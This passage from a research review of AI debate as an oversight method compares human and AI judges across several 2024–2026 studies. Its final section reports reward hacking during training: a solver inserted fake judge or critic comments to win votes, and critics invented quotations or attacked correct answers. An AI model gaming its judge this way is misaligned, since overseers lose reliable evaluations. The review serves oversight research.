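| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

All five kinds of judge did better with debate than with assigned consultancy, and Qwen2.5-7B did 19 percentage points better. Telling the debaters about the judge's beliefs made little difference, but both sides had the same description of those beliefs, and neither had been trained to exploit it.

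Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges "provide more reliable oversight than corresponding human judges". But their main comparison shows accuracy only after debate and after consultancy, not how the AI judges would have answered without any arguments. People started at 63.2% accuracy, so they clearly learned something from their debates. GPT-4o's training data, however, may already have included many of the answers, since CheckCOVID came out in 2023, the year before GPT-4o.

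GPT-4o was also the debater, so as a judge it was assessing its equal. It had screened the claims too, though this may have made the task harder for it by removing claims with obvious answers. Scalable oversight is meant for a weaker supervisor judging a stronger system. Qwen2.5-7B, which is much weaker than GPT-4o, is closer to that situation, and it did no better than people.

It is also unclear why a persona should help, since telling GPT-4o that it distrusts vaccines gives it no obvious advantage in judging claims about antibodies. Of the published consultancy prompts, only the persona version includes a rule for deciding which evidence counts as verified. If the debate prompts differed in the same way, that rule could explain some of the improvement.

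The persona judges were not especially good imitations of people either. They agreed with the human judges in 66.1% of debates. If two judges are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The formula predicts about 61% agreement between people and persona judges, so the personas added at most 5 points, and some of that would arise because certain claims are easy or hard for everyone. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often (67.9%), although the formula predicts only 58% for it. With skeptical judges, adding the persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. In consultancies, however, personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%.

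Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges of the climate claims. As with the COVID-19 claims, both models became more accurate when a consultant defended the right answer and much less accurate when it defended the wrong one. Debate produced smaller gains but was less risky. GPT-4o did better with a stronger model as consultant, while strong and weak consultants swayed Qwen2.5-7B equally easily. GPT-4o's verdicts after debates depended on whether the debater defending the right answer spoke first.

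Rahman and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B in debates "sometimes even improves over the zero-shot baseline", meaning its accuracy without any arguments. The word "sometimes" suggests that debate often did not improve its accuracy.

### A second experiment with people

The closest follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), measured the accuracy of both people and AI judges before and after debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Claude had no sources that were hidden from the judge, so the conditions were less favourable to debate than in the COVID-19 study. Each of the 507 people in the results took part in only one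 session, so practice could not affect the comparison.

Roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, some thought that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and given up, and the false belief made the second answer more attractive. These beliefs were weaker than the ones people hold about COVID-19, which is partly why Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics.

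In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In assigned consultancy, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. About half of the difference between these changes comes from the debate group starting 10 points lower. The final scores differ by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24, so on their own they do not establish that debate was better.

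However, two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller than the headline gain of 16 points, but it starts from near 50% and is based on more people. It is also closer to the 7-point gain in the COVID-19 debates.

The two studies had the most similar results on how judges changed their minds. In the main debate group, 11% of the judges who started out right abandoned their answer, compared with 44% in consultancy. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves at similar rates, 35% in debate and 41% in consultancy. The COVID-19 sessions had the same pattern. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 points without improving accuracy.

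Debate helped people who began with a false general belief, raising their accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%, but this was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, from sources such as NASA, and no subject experts checked them.

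### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues got their highest human scores by combining verdicts. After collecting the data, they sorted 216 people into groups of three who had seen the same debate, and counted each group's majority verdict as one decision. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

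Voting helps when judges are usually right and make different mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

Taking the majority vote of three independent judges would raise accuracy to 64.8% if each judge were right 60% of the time, but lower it to 35.2% if each were right 40% of the time. Accordingly, when most members of a group began with the false general belief, the group's vote was right only 41.7% of the time after debate. Discussion didn't measurably improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked a debate over with other judges and 62.2% after.

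### What the AI judges gained

Without any assigned beliefs, the AI judges knew most of the answers before the debate began.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was just short of significance (p = 0.068). GPT-4o, the model most relevant to the COVID-19 study, was right 86% of the time on obscure scientific subjects without help, and debate did not improve on that. This makes it more plausible that its accuracy on COVID-19 claims came partly from its existing knowledge.

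Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models too weak to evaluate its arguments. They call this explanation tentative, and it doesn't easily fit the human results, since people presumably knew the least about these subjects and gained the most. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had little room to improve, but that doesn't account for Gemma-3-4B, which apparently gave up correct answers after reading arguments for false statements.

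AI judges also handled assigned beliefs differently from people. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold the false general belief, was right 13.1% of the time before debate and only 8.1% afterwards, whereas people with the same false beliefs had moved a long way towards the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs, did improve, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges had instructions both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have treated these demands as contradictory. Their AI judges with assigned beliefs finished at about human accuracy, whereas Rahman and colleagues' persona judges finished well above it. The performance of AI judges with personas seems to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so testing them is a poor substitute for testing people.

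Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Discussion raised accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found uneven results, on code and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy for three of five model pairings and made no difference for the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. Their critic chose which side to take, and in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post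 about the work, they agreed with a commenter that this format is not adversarial. The results are therefore weak evidence about debates in which someone must defend a falsehood.

All these experiments use questions with known answers. Carro and several of the same coauthors had used subjective questions in a 2025 study, *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs*. It found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study could not measure whether debate made judges more accurate. If the result holds for factual questions, it is mildly good news for debate, since a capable model's beliefs are more often true than false.

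### People who trust an AI that is usually right

The human judges in these COVID-19 and science debates had no reason to expect one side to be more reliable than the other, but someone checking a real AI system usually knows the system's answer and expects it to be right. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

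In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with the AI. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, in effect a one-round debate without rebuttals. Overall, people finished with 71% accuracy, lower than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but their improvement was not significantly greater. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis, but the result fits the evidence from the other studies that an opposing case protects judges against a mistaken adviser.

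The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All saw the AI's answer and its reasoning, and half also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. The suggestions did not help. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without them. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and this remained true after the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73% accuracy.

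Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an AI did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest, a strategy that fails once the AI can answer everything they can.

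Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The 3.8-point lead in Rahman and colleagues' climate study is such a result, though a small one. Recchia has since worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues on a study of debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

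### When debaters train to win

Training debaters on the judge's verdicts, as the original proposal intended, gives them many chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) to compare debate with double consultancy. By 2026, researchers were using debate to train models to solve problems.

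Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

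Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model trained directly on the correct answers.

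This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver's replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations.

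Training could override instructions to be honest or dishonest. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the solver lost, so it learned to attack them anyway. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026 on easier mathematics. The solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. An improvement in the answers can therefore hide a decline in the quality of the debate.

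The judge's mistakes may matter more in training than in a single debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. They also found cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. Training on many debates could average out the wrong verdicts in the COVID-19 debates if they were random, but not if they came from systematic errors, such as the biases that worried Irving and Askell.

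Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues used human judges. Mathematical errors are also easier to demonstrate than errors in a disputed reading of the evidence. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, which have no definite answer to check against, judges will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or arguments that are merely plausible.
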